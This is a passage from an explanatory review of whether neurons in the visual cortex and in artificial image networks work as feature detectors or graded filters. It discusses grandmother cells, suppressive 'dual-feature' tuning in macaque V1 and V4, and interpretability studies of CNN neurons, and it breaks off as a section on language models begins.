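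In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers replied that this argument defeats only a caricature of the grandmother cell theory. He argued that the brain could have many copies of a cell for one person, and that each could also respond weakly to similar people. In a model of reading, for example, the unit for the word "dog" becomes partly active for "hog", but it still represents only "dog". On this view, the partial response is a side effect of similarity and not part of the representation.

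Bowers's argument makes the dispute hard to settle with recordings alone, because both sides expect a cell to respond weakly to people who resemble the person it prefers. They disagree about whether later stages use those weaker responses. A cell that responded to several unrelated people would be stronger evidence against Bowers, because similarity could not explain its responses.

How researchers define a response also affects how selective the cells appear. Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted a response only if it exceeded the resting rate by five standard deviations. This threshold avoids mistaking noise for a response, but it treats moderate responses as no response, which makes any cell look more like a detector.

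### Tuning by degrees in the amygdala and hippocampus

Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) used a method that depends less on deciding in advance what counts as the same thing in *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*. In one experiment, 15 patients viewed 500 photographs from 50 categories while the researchers recorded from the amygdala and hippocampus. A network trained to recognise objects supplied a list of visual features for each photograph, and the researchers arranged the photographs on a two-dimensional map so that similar ones lay close together. They then looked for parts of the map where a cell fired more than chance would predict.

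Of the 874 cells that were active enough to analyse, 89 had such a region. On average, each region covered about five categories and 22 photographs. A cell could respond to some members of a category and not others, and when a photograph looked more like those in another category, the response followed its appearance. For example, one cell that responded to chairs also fired more to a photograph labelled "apple". The photograph showed a room with pictures of apples, so it lay among the chairs on the map.

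Cao and colleagues also classified the cells by category, with a lower threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the resting rate. They found 121 category-selective cells, of which 39 responded to a single category and 82 to several. Average responses declined from the most preferred category to the least in the multi-category cells, and dropped more steeply in the single-category cells. The multi-category cells also distinguished the 50 categories better as a population, because each cell helped represent more of them.

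Neither description fits these cells neatly. They are more like the orientation cells of the visual cortex, responding most strongly in a preferred region and more weakly around it, but their region lies in a space of visual features. A cell with a narrow region is close to a detector, while one with a wide region gives a graded response to several kinds of object. Unlike face cells in the inferior temporal cortex, these cells do not encode position along an axis. Only 3.2 per cent passed a test for that kind of tuning, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

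t-SNE, the method that produced the map, keeps similar images together but can distort larger distances, so the size and shape of a region mean little. The researchers confirmed that cells tended to combine similar categories using the network's full set of features, not just the map. But 37 of the 82 cells with several preferred categories responded to categories in separate parts of the map, and visual similarity does not explain those combinations. The concept cells that responded to written names would not fit a map of visual features either.

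In Cao and colleagues' memory experiments, patients were more likely to remember pictures that fell within the cells' preferred regions, and the cells' activity predicted how well patients performed. This suggests that the tuning matters for memory, although a picture that attracts attention could both activate the cells and be easier to remember.

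## What does a cell convey when a stimulus suppresses it?

A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a stimulus can suppress a cell only if the cell is already firing. A cell that fires at rest can therefore signal by firing more or less, whereas a cell that is silent at rest can signal only by firing more. Some of Rolls's face cells fired below their resting rate in response to certain faces. Many artificial units don't have this limit because their values can be negative.

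### Room to fall

Suppose one cell has a baseline of 20 spikes per second and another 0.25, and a later stage counts their spikes for a tenth of a second. The first cell produces 2 spikes on average at rest. If a stimulus lowers its rate to 5 spikes per second, the average falls to half a spike. With Poisson counts, the cell is then silent in 61 per cent of windows instead of 14 per cent. One silent window is weak evidence of suppression, but ten such independent cells would together produce about 20 spikes at rest and 5 when suppressed, which the later stage would rarely confuse. The cell with the low baseline is already silent in about 98 per cent of windows, so suppressing it barely changes its spike count.

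A raised baseline costs energy and, as in the orientation example, makes weak excitation harder to read. In return, the cell gains a second kind of response. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, describe the benefit as a difference in entropy, like Butts and Goldman's but calculated for the cell's responses $r$ instead of the stimulus $x$:

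$$I(x;r) = H(r) - H(r \mid x)$$

More varied responses increase the first term. The second term reflects noise and is zero for a noiseless cell. If 10 per cent of images excite such a cell and the rest leave it at its baseline, it conveys 0.47 bits per image. If a further 10 per cent suppress it, it conveys 0.92 bits. A real cell gains less because its responses are noisy, and very little if the features that suppress it rarely appear.

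### A digital twin for each cell

Karantzas and colleagues analysed recordings from 453 cells in V1 and 394 in V4, using two macaques for each area. The monkeys kept their eyes on a spot while natural images appeared for 120 milliseconds each, 15 in a row. A session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images and a smaller set that the researchers repeated many times.

A monkey can't view a million images in one session, so the researchers built a "digital twin" of each cell, a computer model that predicts the cell's response to any image. The twins use visual features from networks already trained to classify photographs, and the researchers used the recordings to fit the weights on those features for each cell.

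The researchers tested the twins by comparing their predictions with the cells' average responses to images left out of training, 75 for V1 and 150 for V4. They kept a cell if the correlation exceeded 0.4, a lenient standard, since a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation. In V1, 443 cells passed (98 per cent), but only 205 passed in V4 (52 per cent). The researchers then masked 1.2 million photographs to the relevant part of the visual field, gave them all the same overall contrast, and ran them through the twins.

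### From sparse to non-sparse

A cell is "sparse" in this study if a few images excite it strongly and most leave it near its baseline. Karantzas and colleagues measured this with skewness:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

Here $r_i$ is the response to image $i$ out of $n$, $\bar r$ is the average response and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Skewness is zero if the responses spread equally far above and below the average, and large if there is a long tail of strong responses. Adding a constant to every firing rate changes the sparseness measure that Rolls and Tovee used, but not the skewness.

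A low baseline can still raise the skewness, because it cuts off the responses that would have fallen below zero. Suppose images push a cell's rate up or down by amounts that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second. With a baseline of 40 spikes per second, almost nothing is cut off and the skewness is about 0. With a baseline of zero, all the suppression disappears and the skewness is 1.6. If the cell also needs a push of 10 spikes per second before it fires, the skewness is 4.1.

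The real cells formed a continuum from sparse to non-sparse in both areas. The researchers set the cutoff at a skewness of 2.0, that of an exponential distribution, which classed 315 of the 443 V1 cells and 168 of the 205 V4 cells as non-sparse. The skewness of the predicted responses correlated with that of the recorded responses at 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4.

Cells with higher baselines had less skewed responses. Their median response to natural images was also higher and lay near the baseline, so images moved their firing rates both up and down. The median matters because low skewness alone does not show that a cell can be suppressed. In the example above, the cell with a baseline of zero has a skewness of 1.6 and would count as non-sparse, although no image could lower its rate.

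### The images that suppress a cell

If a cell were a detector for one feature, the images that drove it least would share only the absence of that feature. Karantzas and colleagues looked for these images by ranking the photographs by predicted response and by synthesising new images. Synthesis began with random noise and changed the image in small steps that raised or lowered the twin's predicted response. The results are the cell's "most exciting" and "least exciting" inputs.

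In non-sparse V1 cells, the most exciting images contained edges and gratings at particular angles, as expected. The least exciting images were just as orderly, but differed from the preferred pattern in orientation, stripe width or position, or texture, and often in several of these. Standard models of V1 cells do not predict this. A simulated simple cell's least exciting images had the preferred orientation with light and dark shifted, while a simulated complex cell's had no common pattern.

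V4 cells preferred more complicated features, such as curved contours, textures, colour combinations and eye-like shapes, and different features of similar complexity suppressed them. The researchers checked these impressions with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. For all 168 non-sparse V4 cells and 281 of the 315 V1 cells, the ten least activating images resembled one another more than they resembled random images. Karantzas and colleagues call this pattern "dual-feature selectivity", meaning that one feature excites the cell and a distinct one suppresses it.

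### Does the suppression happen in a living animal?

The researchers did not show the synthesised images to the monkeys. Instead, they took the test image that each cell's twin predicted would produce the weakest response and checked the cell's recorded response to it. In non-sparse cells, that response was usually among the lowest and below the baseline. In sparse cells, it could fall anywhere in the range, because most of their responses were near the baseline and differed mainly by chance. The researchers also trained a second set of models, with a different design in V4, and the two sets gave matching predictions about which images were extreme. The predictions are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one model, but both sets were trained on the same recordings.

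Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) ran the missing experiment in V4 in an independent study, *A Tale of Two Tails*. From 500,000 photographs, they selected the ten that models predicted would excite each recorded site most and the ten predicted to suppress it most. In a later session, they showed these to a macaque along with hundreds of random photographs. At the typical site, the response to the preferred images exceeded 98.5 per cent of the responses to random images, while the response to the "anti-preferred" images exceeded only 5.5 per cent. The anti-preferred images also produced less firing than a blank grey screen.

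Karantzas's monkeys saw images without a break, so earlier images could have tired the cells and lowered their rates below the baseline measured beforehand. Gondur and colleagues also addressed this problem, by showing a grey screen before each image. However, they took the comparison rate from the grey screen after the image, so a rebound in firing would make the suppression look stronger than it was.

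Karantzas and colleagues describe Gondur's recordings as multi-unit, so one electrode may pick up several cells, and the preferred and anti-preferred features at a site could belong to different cells. Karantzas's recordings separated single cells, so each study supplies the main evidence the other lacks. Together they are strong evidence that particular images suppress V4 cells.

Synthesised images may be a poor guide to this suppression. In Gondur's recordings, synthesised and natural images excited V4 sites about equally well, but natural images suppressed them more strongly.

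### A line between two features

A cell with two features could switch between three states: excited, resting and suppressed. Karantzas and colleagues found that the predicted responses changed gradually instead. They used DreamSim to measure how similar each of 200,000 images was to a V4 cell's most activating image ($s_+$) and to its least activating one ($s_-$), then fitted

$$r \approx \beta_0 + \beta_+ s_+ + \beta_- s_-$$

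In many non-sparse cells, the response rose with similarity to the most activating image and fell with similarity to the least activating one. The fit explained 23 per cent of the variation in non-sparse cells on average and 13 per cent in sparse ones. Replacing both images with random ones reduced these figures to 4 and 2 per cent. Replacing only the least activating image made the fit worse for non-sparse cells but hardly changed it for sparse ones.

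The controls show that both features matter. Karantzas and colleagues also write that activity varied "approximately linearly" along the line between the features, but the straight-line fit left 77 per cent of the variation unexplained. It shows a trend, but is too loose to recover what the cell saw from its response. The responses were also the twins' predictions, which contain no trial-to-trial noise. In V1 the fit was even weaker, perhaps because DreamSim captures simple edges poorly.

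A rate near the baseline is especially ambiguous. An image that resembles neither feature could produce it, and so could an image that resembles both, if the excitation and suppression cancel. As with orientation, telling these cases apart would require the responses of other cells.

Seeing a cell's anti-preferred images as well as its preferred ones also helps people predict its behaviour. Gondur and colleagues asked volunteers which of two images would drive a model of a V4 site more strongly. Volunteers who had seen examples of both kinds did best, while those who had seen only preferred images did about as well as those who had seen no examples.

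### More than one kind of grating

Two features may still be too few to describe a V4 cell. In *Neural Responses to Polar, Hyperbolic, and Cartesian Gratings in Area V4*, Gallant and colleagues (1996) tested 103 V4 cells in anaesthetised macaques with three families of grating. Cartesian gratings have straight stripes. Polar gratings form rings, spokes or spirals, and hyperbolic gratings have stripes that curve like hyperbolas.

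Some cells were very selective, especially for hyperbolic gratings, but most responded to all three families. Only 18 cells had a significantly different peak response to the best grating from one family than to the best of the other two. In 74 of the rest, the three peaks were within a factor of two of one another. All but two cells conveyed significant information about which grating the monkey was viewing, and 87 had an orderly tuning curve in at least two families. *Selectivity for polar, hyperbolic, and Cartesian gratings in macaque visual cortex* had earlier reported a similar mixture, in which 16 per cent of 118 cells preferred polar or hyperbolic gratings and 8 per cent preferred Cartesian ones.

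Gallant and colleagues concluded that V4 cells are neither simple feature detectors nor simple filters "within a single restricted stimulus space". The restriction matters because a cell that measures position along some direction in a much larger space of images could have orderly tuning in all three families of gratings. The result therefore rules out a filter for straight gratings but not graded filters in general. Karantzas's line between two natural features could be such a direction. Gallant's curves could not have revealed it, because each had a single peak and the gratings covered only a small part of what a V4 cell might respond to.

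### Features that many cells share

A feature that excites one cell often suppresses another. Karantzas and colleagues took the 15 most and 15 least activating images for each cell and predicted how every other cell in the same area would respond to them. Random images produced strong, moderate and weak responses about equally often. A cell's most activating images excited many other cells strongly. Its least activating images tended to excite some cells strongly and suppress others, with fewer responses in between. Images chosen for one monkey's cells had similar effects on the other monkey's cells.

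This suggests that the cells in an area draw on a common set of features, but the models may have contributed to the overlap. The V4 twins all used the same fixed network, so they could respond only to features that network had learned. Karantzas and colleagues followed the modelling method of *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*. In its assessment of that paper's first version, eLife asked for more controls to show where the similarity between cells comes from and how much the results depend on the model.

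V4 sites' preferred and anti-preferred features seem to be paired without any rule. Gondur and colleagues found that two sites with similar preferred features were no more likely than chance to have similar anti-preferred ones. If that holds for single cells, we couldn't infer what suppresses a V4 cell from what excites it, and a low firing rate would convey information that is missing when we describe the cell only by its preferred feature.

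Mice show much the same pattern. Karantzas and colleagues recorded 1,074 cells from V1 and two neighbouring visual areas in eight mice, and 999 of them passed the test for a good twin. Cells with higher baselines were again less sparse, and the most and least activating images of non-sparse cells again seemed coherent. The species share this arrangement of excitation and suppression, but the features themselves differ.

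### What the reviewers questioned

In its published assessments, the journal eLife called the first version of the study an "important" advance and the revised version a "fundamental" one, and judged the evidence "compelling" both times. Karantzas and colleagues replied that they had clarified the text without adding new analyses.

One reviewer wrote in the published reviews that the models failed to capture a large enough share of V4 cells to "cast doubt on the validity of the V4 results". Karantzas and colleagues replied that V4 cells have more complex tuning, that the models lacked information about the surrounding scene and the preceding images, and that they had analysed only well-predicted cells. The last point supports their conclusions about those cells but not about V4 as a whole. The 168 non-sparse cells are 43 per cent of the 394 they recorded, and the share would be 91 per cent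 if every excluded cell were also non-sparse. The models' accuracy was only weakly related to skewness, so the true figure is probably between these extremes.

The same reviewer objected that giving images equal overall contrast does not make them equally strong stimuli for a cell that responds nonlinearly. The researchers agreed and added that contrast might still account for some of the suppression. Contrast is unlikely to explain most of the suppression in V4, since preferred and anti-preferred images had similar contrast on average in Gondur's results.

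The other reviewer asked whether 2.0 was a good threshold and requested examples of cells near it. The reply was that the threshold was a convenience and the key findings did not depend on its exact value. That is reasonable for a continuum, but the searches for suppressive features covered only cells below the threshold, so "dual-feature selectivity" describes the non-sparse cells, not the visual cortex in general.

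The first reviewer also doubted that the term was "really a major conceptual advance", because earlier studies had shown that natural images and complex objects can suppress cells selectively. Karantzas and colleagues cited more of that work and argued that their contribution was the common set of features from which cells draw both preferences. On this evidence, the reviewer has a point about single cells. The claim about the population is more original, but it depends more heavily on the models.

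### Does anything read the suppression?

Gondur and colleagues tested how useful suppression could be for recognising objects. They trained a network to do this from the responses of their V4 models, using either the full range of responses or only those above a threshold. Without the responses below the threshold, the network needed about 2.5 times as many units to reach the same accuracy.

The models' responses therefore contain the information, and a trained reader can use it. The advantage is probably smaller in a brain, because the models predict average responses, whereas a real reader would have to tell half a spike from two spikes in a tenth of a second. Neither study altered the suppressed responses in an animal or measured their effect on a later area or on behaviour. Karantzas and colleagues did not establish what causes the suppression. Inhibitory cells might target particular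 features, which would fit recent maps of connections in the mouse cortex, or the suppressed cell might lose some of the excitation that maintains its baseline.

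## Do neurons in image networks do their work only at high activation?

Researchers can measure how much a neuron's weaker responses matter by running an image network on every picture in a large collection and switching the neuron off. For years, however, they described neurons in these networks almost entirely by their strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of its effect on the network's output.

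### How the neurons got their names

A neuron in a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image, so it produces a map of activations. The simplest way to name the neuron is to look at the images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng note that one automatic method, MILAN, uses the top 15 images in a set of 50,000, and another, CLIP-Dissect, uses the top 100.

Network dissection names neurons by where they respond. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 1 per cent of positions across all the images. A separate program marked where each of 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours appeared. The researchers then scored the match between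 the neuron and each concept:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in either region}}$$

Bau and colleagues labelled each neuron with its highest-scoring concept and counted it as a match if the score was at least 4 per cent. Among the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 kinds of object. The 4 per cent threshold is less lenient than it sounds, because the method limits the scores. If airplanes filled 0.2 per cent of all positions, a neuron whose most active 1 per cent of positions included every airplane would score only 20 per cent.

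Neuron 150 scored 9 per cent for airplanes, although its training images had no airplane labels. On a different collection of images, a threshold on its peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two groups.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether the network used these neurons. The four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these four were removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

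The neurons therefore affect the network's decisions in ways that fit their names. But ablation cannot separate the effects of a neuron's weak responses from those of its strong ones, and the names are based only on the top 1 per cent of activations. Even for those activations, a name can be wrong. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that matched "cat" best under a similar method but seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

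### Are there any object detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* whether such neurons should be called object detectors. The group included Jeffrey Bowers, who had defended grandmother cells, so they had no objection to detectors in principle. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet and compared several measures of selectivity on the 721,536 that the network classified correctly.

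The measures gave sharply different results for the same neurons. Under one common criterion, a neuron is an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activate it most show the same kind of object. A neuron in one of AlexNet's later layers easily met this criterion, since 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But the collection contained 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 included only 5 per cent of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues also found the threshold that best balanced finding monarchs against rejecting everything else, and more than 99 per cent of the images above it did not show a monarch.

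No neuron the researchers examined responded more to every image in one category than to every image outside it. The best neuron responded more to only 8 per cent of the images in its preferred category than to every image outside it. In three other networks, none of the neurons with the highest dissection scores for buses met the 75 per cent criterion.

The figure is as high as 99 per cent partly because monarchs are rare. Other images outnumber them by about 580 to one, so if a neuron responded to every monarch and just 1 per cent of the other images, 85 per cent of the images it responded to would still not be monarchs. Such a neuron would be a poor butterfly detector by itself but very useful to a later layer that could combine it with thousands of others. Gale and colleagues concluded that the monarch neuron responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other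 categories. On that view, its moderate responses to other images need not be errors, because those images may contain the feature too.

### A family of curve detectors

Curves make a better test than butterflies because researchers can draw them at any angle and size. InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs, has ten neurons in one early layer that respond to curves of different orientations. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied these neurons in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

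Each curve-detecting neuron responds most to curves at one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. As its response fades, those tuned to nearby orientations respond more strongly. The tuning curves look much like those of orientation cells in the visual cortex. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on the neurons, which respond to a wide range of curvatures.

To find out what the weaker responses mean, Cammarata and colleagues sampled images across the whole range of one neuron, number 379:

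- The strongest activations came from clear curves at the preferred orientation.
- Weak activations came from imperfect curves, which were too flat, slightly tilted or interrupted by an angle.
- Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and sometimes from curves about 45 degrees off.
- The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off.

The network sets the neuron's negative values to zero before passing them on. Like a cortical cell with no baseline firing, the neuron therefore cannot signal suppression. Its output is the same for a curve facing the wrong way and a blank wall, so a later layer can distinguish them only with input from another neuron in the family.

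Neuron 379 was active in only 11 per cent of cases, and stronger activations were progressively rarer, so the histogram test would class it as neither a detector nor a filter. Its positive activations followed an exponential distribution, so we can calculate how much each range contributes to its total output. In an exponential distribution, the 1.8 per cent of values more than four times the average contribute 9 per cent of the total, and the 63 per cent below the average contribute 26 per cent. Most of the neuron's output therefore comes from activations between one and four times its average positive activation.

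Cammarata, one of the researchers, also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron. The team weighted each activation level by its size and frequency, and estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to misfires and to subtle curves that Cammarata had missed, and argued that any second function would have to be rare. Some of the images turned out to contain faint curves, but 45 per cent is a lot to explain this way.

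The neuron is also a flawed measuring instrument, because barely visible changes in the angle or bend of a drawn curve could shift its activation by several standard deviations. This makes the slope of its tuning curve rough, and the advantage of reading the sloping side depends on a smooth slope.

### How later layers use the curves

A partial response contributes to the next layer's weighted sums in proportion to its size. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how earlier curve neurons excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. Circle detectors combine curve neurons of every orientation, arranged in a ring. Other neurons combine curve neurons to detect shapes whose curves face away from the centre.

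Suppose a circle detector adds up the activations of eight curve neurons arranged around a ring, each with a maximum activation of 1. A lopsided circle that activates all eight to 0.6 gives a total of 4.8, while half of a perfect circle fully activates four of them and gives a total of 4. If the detector ignored moderate activations, it would respond more strongly to the half circle. This hypothetical example shows why partial responses might help a network detect circles in photographs, where few circles are perfect.

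In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned from the network's connections to build a small set of curve neurons by hand. These neurons responded approximately as the network's own did across a range of curvatures and orientations. The graded tuning therefore follows from how the network assembles curves out of lines and edges.

The connections also show that the network sometimes uses a neuron for something other than what its name suggests. *An Overview of Early Vision* reports that later layers often seem to use "triangle detectors" simply as detectors of several edges, or combine them with many other neurons to find the outlines of objects. Many of the images in which the neurons are used this way probably contain no triangle, so the neurons would be only partly active.

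Some connections can discard weak responses. Many image networks use max pooling between layers, which passes on only the highest activation in each small neighbourhood, so a weak response next to a strong one has no effect.

### What sparse autoencoders added

The ten curve neurons left gaps between their preferred orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layers and found features that filled several of these gaps. These features were represented by combinations of neurons rather than by any single neuron, so a neuron's response could help represent a feature other than the one it was named after.

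One neuron in the layer had puzzled earlier researchers because it responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. As Gorton made the autoencoder use fewer features at once, the third one shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third feature was a product of the method. Gorton also checked features against images from ten evenly spaced activation ranges, not only the highest. Gorton presented a collection of examples rather than a systematic survey.

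Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the separate curve features are an artefact of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction in activation space, so it has to split a continuous range of orientations into separate features. They instead trained a network that groups directions into blocks, in which several numbers are active together. A single block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and the orientation determined the pattern of numbers inside it.

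The largest part of the pattern, 59 per cent of its variation, repeated once per full turn of the curve. In simplified form, that part consists of two numbers:

$$(A\cos\theta,\; A\sin\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the curve's orientation and $A$ is how strongly the curve is present. A neuron that prefers orientation $\theta_i$ and depends only on this part of the block has an activation of $A\cos(\theta - \theta_i)$. It reaches half its maximum either for a full-strength curve 60 degrees from its preferred orientation or for a half-strength curve at that orientation. These two cases produce the same activation but different pairs of numbers, so the block separates two possible meanings of a partial response, the certainty that a feature is present and the feature's value along a dimension.

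Another 18 per cent of the variation repeated twice per turn and 12 per cent repeated three times, so the real tuning is narrower than a simple cosine. Fel and colleagues did not test whether InceptionV1's later layers use the block's structure. Those layers receive the neurons' activations, and the block summarises how those activations vary together.

### Measuring the effect of each range

Oikarinen and Weng tested the neurons' influence directly in ResNet-50, another classifier of photographs. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's answers changed on each image in a standard test set. Their measure of a neuron's impact on an image was

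$$I = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc} - \Delta L}{2}$$

$\Delta\text{Acc}$ is the change in accuracy that the neuron causes, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy. $\Delta L$ is the same for loss, which measures how little probability the network gives to the right answer. A positive impact means that the neuron helped. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron, and calculated the share of the total impact that came from the top fraction $\beta$:

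$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{\text{top }\beta} |I|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |I|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would have 10 per cent of the impact. The averages were:

| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
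| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A strongly activating image matters more than an average one, especially late in the network, where the top 0.03 per cent have about ten times their proportional share. But there are so few of them that their total share is tiny. MILAN's 15 images correspond to the first row, so a description based on them covers about 0.3 per cent of what the neuron does.

The measure can make weaker responses look more useful than they are, partly because it ignores whether a neuron's impact is good or bad. Suppose a neuron reduces the loss by 2 on one image and changes it by 0.1 on each of 100 others, upwards as often as downwards. The one image would account for only 17 per cent of the total impact, even though the effects on the others cancel out. The table therefore shows the spread of a neuron's influence rather than of its usefulness.

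The other limitation is that Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by the neuron's average activation over the whole picture. A neuron that responds very strongly to one small object could have a low average, so its effect would be counted in the weaker range. This matters less at the end of the network, because the final classifier receives only the averages. Even there, the top 10 per cent of images accounted for less than half of the impact.

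### Why the top can matter so little

Most of the result follows from weak activations being much more common than strong ones. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 0.1 per cent of inputs and an activation of 2 on 10 per cent. Over 100,000 inputs, the 100 strong activations add up to 1,000 and the 10,000 weak ones add up to 20,000. A unit in the next layer that responds in proportion to the activation therefore gets 20 times as much total signal from the weak activations, although each strong one contributes five times as much as each weak one.

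The ratio depends on how the next neuron responds to the activation. If the effect grew with the square of the activation, the weaker range would have only 4 times the total effect of the stronger range. If the next neuron stayed inactive until its input exceeded 5, the weaker range would have no effect unless other neurons supplied the rest of the input.

A defender of the detector description can also reply that totals are the wrong measure, because a rare strong response may decide exactly the cases that matter, while thousands of weak ones slightly shift answers that were never in doubt. An average can hide such effects. In the ski resort experiment, removing the 20 most important neurons made the network almost useless at recognising ski resorts, but its accuracy across all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent.

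Oikarinen and Weng's measure partly addresses this objection, because half of it depends on whether the network's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. But it gives every image equal weight. Someone studying why a network misses a rare disease in medical scans could reasonably give more weight to scans that show the disease, and might then find that the strongest activations mattered most. The share of a neuron's work done at high activation therefore depends on how that work is defined.

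### Different inputs at different levels

For curve detectors, weaker activations mostly come from weaker versions of the preferred stimulus, but Oikarinen and Weng found that a name taken from a neuron's top images is often a poor guide to its weaker responses. They divided each neuron's activation range into eight equal steps and plotted which kinds of image appeared in each. Neuron 140 in the last group of layers responded to birds throughout its range, but to different birds at different levels. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dogs and similar animals lower down, so methods that used only the top images missed the dogs.

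Neuron 136's partial response seems to signal a different feature from its peak response, although sleds and dogs appear together in photographs. A neuron in another network responded to bald eagles as well as to military ships and aircraft.

### Building a linear explanation

Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, and $w_i$ is the concept's weight. The result predicts the neuron's activation at every level, not only near the maximum.

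They first estimated the probability of every concept in every image, using either human labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. They then fitted a weight for each concept to predict the neuron's activations on 70 per cent of the images, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. To build a short explanation, they added one concept at a time, choosing whichever improved the predictions most. They stopped at ten concepts, or when another would raise the correlation between predicted and real activations by less than 0.02. Explanations for neurons in the last group of layers of ResNet-50 averaged between four and five concepts.

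For neuron 136, the largest weights were 2.78 for snowmobiles, 2.60 for skis and 1.97 for sleds. In a weighted sum, different inputs can produce the same activation. If a simpler neuron had weights of 3 for skis and 1 for dogs, an activation of 1 could come from a clear photograph of a dog or from an image with a one-in-three chance of containing skis.

To score the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng used a different version of SigLIP to predict activations on 10,000 new images. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations when SigLIP had supplied the concepts, and 0.29 when the concepts came from human labels. The best earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, reached 0.19, and network dissection reached 0.12. With predictions from a model in another family, the score for the SigLIP explanations fell to 0.30 but was still the highest.

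They also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this disturbed the network. A perfect prediction would score 1, and replacing every activation with the neuron's average would score 0. The new explanations scored 0.07, compared with about 0.02 for the best earlier method.

The linear explanations are clearly better than names taken from the top images, but they leave most of each neuron's behaviour unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation. Oikarinen and Weng suspected that many neurons have no simple explanation. Their results therefore give stronger evidence that weaker activations influence the network than they do about what those activations mean.

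Results were more mixed for vision transformers, a newer type of network. In one of them, explanations for last-layer neurons averaged fewer than two concepts. Oikarinen and Weng thought this was because the neurons tended to be either close to single-concept detectors or very hard to interpret. For a few neurons, the predicted activations correlated with the real ones at above 0.9.

### Newer vision models

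This division may be wider in larger networks. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that responded alike across independently trained vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. The number of these shared neurons grew more slowly than the models did. At a typical rate, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many shared ones. In one family of models, the shared neurons became more selective for a single visual feature as the models grew, while the others became less selective.

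This partly supports detectors, but only at the highest activations. Dravid and colleagues judged selectivity by showing a language model the 20 images that activated each neuron most strongly, so they could have counted a shared neuron as selective even if it had a second role at lower activations, like neuron 136.

Fel and colleagues found more direct evidence of graded codes in DINOv3, a recent vision model that learned without labels. The blocks they extracted used between two and four dimensions on average, even when they could use up to 16. As the researchers moved a simulated sun around a scene, one block's overall strength rose and fell with the scene's brightness. This block's intermediate values are as informative as its highest, because it tracks brightness across a range instead of detecting one level.

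They also rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and tested how well simple decoders could still use them. Performance at classifying images and marking out objects barely fell until the rounding had removed about 20 per cent of the variation in the activations. Depth estimation kept 95 per cent of its accuracy only if the rounding removed no more than about 10 per cent. Fine differences in activation therefore matter more for measuring a quantity than for naming an object. But the rounding affected strong and weak activations together, so this test does not isolate the effect of the weak ones.

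Image generators provide evidence that later layers respond to such differences. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a block for pretzels in Stable Diffusion XL, a model that generates images from text. When they moved the activity to different points within the block, the model still drew pretzels but twisted, braided and knotted them differently.

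## Do weak activations in language models carry usable information?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and the neurons in each layer take that list as input and add to it. Whether later layers can receive a neuron's weak response depends first on the neuron's activation function, the rule that turns its total input into an output.

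### What the activation function lets through

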